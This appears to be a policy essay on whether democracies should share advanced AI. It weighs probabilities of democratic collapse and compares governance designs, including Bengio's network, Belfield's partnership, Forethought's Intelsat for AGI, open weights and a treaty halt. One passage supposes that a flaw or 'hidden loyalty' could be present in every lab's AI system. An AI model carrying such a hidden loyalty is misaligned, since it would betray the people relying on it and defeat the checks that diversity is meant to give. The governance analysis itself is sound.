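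Suppose five democracies have advanced AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of becoming an autocracy over some period. The chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If only one democracy had the AI, both chances would be 5%. Sharing therefore makes it far less likely that every country with advanced AI is an autocracy, but more than four times as likely that at least one is.

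Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the healthy members can contain a fallen one. Call the chance that they can't *q*. If nobody could contain a single leader that fell, the danger with one country is 5%. With five it is roughly 23% of *q*, which is smaller only if *q* is below about 22%. Containment therefore has to work at least 78% of the time. The requirement gets stricter as more countries join:

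| Countries with advanced AI | At least one fails | All fail | Containment must work at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 49% of the time |
| 5 | 23% | 3 in 10 million | 78% |
| 10 | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion | 88% |

Extra members may also make containment easier because more countries can take part in it. The table therefore doesn't prove that two members are better than ten.

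The figures for all members failing are far too optimistic, because one cause could bring down several democracies at once. If a common cause has probability *c*, and each country also has an independent risk *p* of failing without it, the chance that all *n* fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

However many members join, the chance that all of them fail can't drop below *c*, the chance that a common cause makes them all fail. If five members each have a 5% chance of failing independently (*p*) and *c* is 1%, the chance that all five fail is about 1%, roughly 32,000 times the 3 in 10 million it would be without a common cause. A sixth member would make almost no difference, so the network would do better to look for the common cause.

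A world war or a wave of democratic breakdowns could be such a cause, but sharing AI can create one too. If the laboratories in Bengio's network all built on the same methods, a flaw or hidden loyalty in one system might be present in all of them, leaving nobody with an unaffected system to counter the others. The laboratories could lower this risk by sharing results but training their systems separately, on different data and with different methods. That would cost more, and some members would probably fall behind.

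The calculation also assumes that the members are equally powerful. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about four times as much AI compute as all other countries except China combined. The collapse of democracy in New Zealand would be easy to contain, but the other members would be far weaker than an undemocratic United States even if they all had the same model.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

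The other members could contain a fallen member by deterring its ruler or by blocking an attack. Deterrence doesn't require good defences, because a ruler who expects severe retaliation may hold back even if his first strike would succeed. Having several members of similar strength therefore helps deter conquest even if AI makes attacking much easier than defending. Britain and France would also still have nuclear weapons.

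Retaliation does little to protect against an accident, a rogue AI or a terrorist with a stolen model. The other democracies then have to stop the damage, and their ability to do this varies by field. In computer security, the owner of a program can use AI to find and fix its flaws before an attacker sees the code. But a fix protects only the machines that have it installed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier.

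Defenders look worse off against biological attacks. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials and while factories were still expanding production. Better AI would shorten the design stage, which already took only days. Governments could prepare by stockpiling masks and improving ventilation, neither of which requires an AI as good as the attacker's.

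Bengio points out that many defences need several governments to act together, because both computer and biological viruses cross borders. This is a good reason to cooperate on defence, but it doesn't show that every member should hold its own frontier system. If one careless laboratory could start a pandemic that the others couldn't stop, having five laboratories instead of one would make an accident more likely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar point about theft, and argues that preventing it matters more the more AI favours attackers.

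The order in which capabilities arrive could matter as much as the final balance. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests that countries have less to fear from sharing other capabilities if defenders get strong tools first. Governments can influence that order through what they fund. Bengio's proposal to develop defences first would be sensible even if countries shared nothing else.

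### Who would hold the weights, the chips and the votes

The most developed designs come from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, and from Forethought. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI".

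| Design | Who holds the weights and chips | Who decides | If the United States falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Each laboratory, with some pooled chips | The members jointly, with no set voting rule | Other laboratories keep systems of similar strength |
| US-led partnership | Data centres in the United States | The US government, after consulting allies | Allies can leave, but the data centres stay |
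| Intelsat for AGI | Half the chips in the United States; encrypted weights split among the founders | The US has 52% of votes; major decisions need wider support | Others can withhold their part of the key or shut down the data centres |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Each developer, when it publishes | Everyone keeps the published models but may not get the next ones |
| Agreed halt | Nobody has superintelligence | The parties to a treaty | The new ruler could restart with the most chips |

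Belfield compares the partnership he proposes to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which allies get access according to what they pay. He argues that Washington should include allies because they would share a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, they have chips, talent and energy that the project needs, and their involvement would force the project's leaders to explain themselves. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the government hid the spending from most of Congress and even from the vice president.

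He ranks the partnership above purely private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project higher on security, and the partnership last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate.

He also expects the United States to keep the final decision, because any equal voting system could leave it outvoted or deadlocked. Allies could object or leave, which would restrain an administration that needed their money and chips. It would do much less to restrain a usurper once the data centres were running on American soil, because he would still have the AI after the allies left. If a smaller ally became an autocracy instead, the United States could cut off its access. The partnership therefore protects fairly well against any member becoming an autocracy except the United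 States, which is the case Bengio warns about.

### The Intelsat model

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built it alone, but chose to share the project because it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It signed the first agreement with its allies in August 1964, only two years after Congress passed the law that started the project. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

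Votes depended on how much each country used the system. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5% under the first agreement. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. In practice most decisions were unanimous. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

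The version for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make things the chip industry needs. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves would get 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to new members and companies.

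Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing weights, deploying a model or choosing its basic values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States might be able to win a two-thirds vote alone. Companies could own shares but could not vote. If they bought all of the remaining 23%, and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share of the vote would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would then stop the United States from acting alone.

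Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the rules. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine founders. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of falling, the chance that six fell would be about one in a million. Kill switches would let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres.

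If any one founder could use the switch alone, though, a single member that became an autocracy could stop the whole project or threaten to. If each of nine founders has a 5% chance of becoming an autocracy, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent a single autocrat from stopping the project, but the others might then respond too slowly to an American seizure. Soldiers who took over a data centre could cut its outside connections before anyone in Tokyo or Berlin understood what was happening.

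Encryption also protects the weights less while the model is running. Belfield describes chips that begin a large training run only after every partner has approved it, and others that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission. Those would make a seized data centre less useful, since the permissions would eventually run out if its connections were cut. Engineers still have to make such chips good enough for this, and a government with years to work on them might get around the restrictions.

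Forethought also expects a coalition to be less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because each member would insist on protection against the others. In addition, the typical leader of a democracy doesn't want to be a dictator, but a single country might happen to elect one who does. This reasoning is persuasive for decisions that six founders must approve, but less so for the many that a president with 52% of the votes could make alone.

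### One project or several

An international project could replace the competing American companies, which would have drawbacks even if the votes were fair. In 2024, Forethought compared having one Western AGI project with having several. Its best guess was that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it stressed that the answer was very unclear.

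A single project would stop Western companies from racing one another. It could also pool their chips and gain a longer lead over China, which would leave time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might centralise and accelerate its own work in response, and a publicly funded project meant to beat China would be politically hard to pause. Competition between companies also has some safety benefits, since they look for faults in each other's systems and may publish safety research to seem more responsible.

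A single project would give spies fewer places to attack and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a much more tempting target, and a large enough project might have more staff and buildings to guard than several small ones combined. Governments could instead require every company to have good security.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would remove the rival laboratories that could expose an abuse, and it would probably give the public less access to the best AI because it wouldn't need to sell it to keep up with competitors. It would also work more closely with the president. An international board could replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide, but its members can waive a rule, while competitors have a financial reason to keep looking for faults.

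Forethought suggests ways to get some of the benefits of both a single project and several. A single project could do only the main training and the safety tests, then pass models almost as good as its best to several companies, which would adapt and sell them. With several projects, a rule could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, that would keep competitors about eight months behind. If progress accelerated, the delay would shrink, because the rule limits the ratio of effective compute between the models rather than the time between them.

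The same rule could apply between countries. It would give allies much of what Bengio wants, systems near enough to the leader's to matter, without a new international laboratory. A usurper would presumably stop selling, but the allies would keep the models they already had. They would need enough chips to run and improve those models, and most allies lack them today.

Forethought's 2026 note nevertheless leans towards an international project over three alternatives: a purely American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN. The case for an international project is much stronger when the alternative is the American government project, where the same president would control both the state and the only advanced AI, than when it is regulated companies. Concentrated power is one of the author's main reasons for doubting that an international project is better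 than the companies.

### Publishing the weights, or agreeing to stop

Publishing a model's weights is the fullest form of sharing. No president can then cut off an ally or an opposition party that has its own copy, and researchers everywhere can look for hidden faults. In 2023 Bengio acknowledged that restricting the open release of very powerful systems could concentrate power, even when the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

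But publishing a model also gives it permanently to every autocracy and criminal group with enough chips to run it. This makes the number of possible failures in the earlier calculation very large, so open release is safe only if the rest of the world can contain the model's worst uses.

Publishing advanced models openly would not fully protect against a leader who turned against democracy, because he could keep the newest system for himself and would have more chips than anyone else to run the older ones. Developers could publish each model after a delay, once defenders had used it to repair important software. Something like this already happens without being planned, since the best open models lag the frontier by four to eight months. But it depends mostly on Chinese companies, which could stop publishing whenever they or their government chose.

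An agreed halt would instead prevent superintelligence from being built, so a usurper would have none to take over. The usurper could still use existing AI for surveillance, propaganda and hacking, so a halt would protect other countries more than the usurper's own citizens. Unlike a partnership of democracies, a halt would also have to include China, because otherwise the Americans would expect to lose their lead by complying.

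Belfield proposes an agreement on advanced chips in which countries would check compliance by registering each chip, tracing who was responsible for it and auditing data centres at random. They could also check roughly where a chip was by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take longer to arrive from the wrong country. Countries that refused to take part would not be able to buy the best chips.

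Any limit on computing power would have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then in about two years a developer could do with 10²⁶ operations what takes 10²⁷ today. A growing number of data centres could then break the agreement, so inspectors would have more places to watch.

The worst case is again a breakdown in the United States. A new ruler who threw out the inspectors would already have most of the world's AI chips installed, and denying him new ones would take years to have much effect. Other countries would at least have time to respond while he trained a superintelligence. They could gain more time by keeping the largest clusters in several countries, or by requiring chips that need foreign permission for very large training runs. A halt therefore needs some of the same shared controls as an international project.

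### Why the leading state might refuse or defect

The United States accepted limits on its control of Intelsat partly because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. It gave up later influence in exchange for control at the start, when the members would choose the type of satellite. American leaders may expect their lead in AI to grow, and Forethought recognises that they would then be less willing to make the same trade.

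Cost-sharing gives the United States less reason to seek partners than projected costs suggest. Forethought notes that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make partners attractive, but private investors already fund American AI on a scale that no allied government has matched. Allies have more to offer in the supply chain, which gives them more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, when it considered building its own satellites and found that it lacked the technology.

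That bargaining power would decline if the project's AI helped the United States replace its imports. Forethought's draft treaty postpones the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI, the United States might need nothing from its partners. Allies would be safer insisting on split keys and foreign data centres before they delivered the chips than relying on a promise to negotiate later.

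Suppose the United States gets 52% of the benefits if it stays in the project, all of them if it seizes the project successfully, and 20% if it tries and fails. Seizing the project gives it a larger expected share when the chance of success is above 40%. Good locks could lower that chance, and trade penalties could make failure worse, so an ordinary government would probably keep its word.

A usurper would calculate differently. The 52% belongs to the country, and he might lose office or go to prison if he didn't seize the project, so he might try even with a 10% chance of success. Profit shares and trade penalties therefore mainly help persuade a healthy democracy to join, while the locks must be strong enough to stop a ruler who doesn't care what his country loses.

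Other democracies could still persuade Washington to share. Forethought advises them to form a coalition first, as the Europeans did in the satellite talks, and then negotiate with the United States together. They could offer privileged access to chips, or threaten to withhold machines, close their markets or start a rival project. The State Department's draft letter in August against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that Washington might resist even the coalition. Belfield considers a rival allied project possible but clearly second best, because Japan and South Korea depend on American protection.

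Sharing could also make the United States safer from attack. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise strike from a joint project, because an American president would find it hard to win several allies' support for one in secret. The project could also show China some of its safety tests without revealing how the models work. He would start with a pilot, in which the partners build one data centre and train one model to test the arrangement before they commit larger sums.

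American politicians might also want to share control for domestic reasons. A party that expects to lose the next presidential election has reason to put some control of the AI beyond the next president's reach, just as it might want to confirm judges before it leaves office. The best time to make such an agreement would be while neither party was confident of winning, because each would then have to consider the possibility of its opponents controlling the AI.
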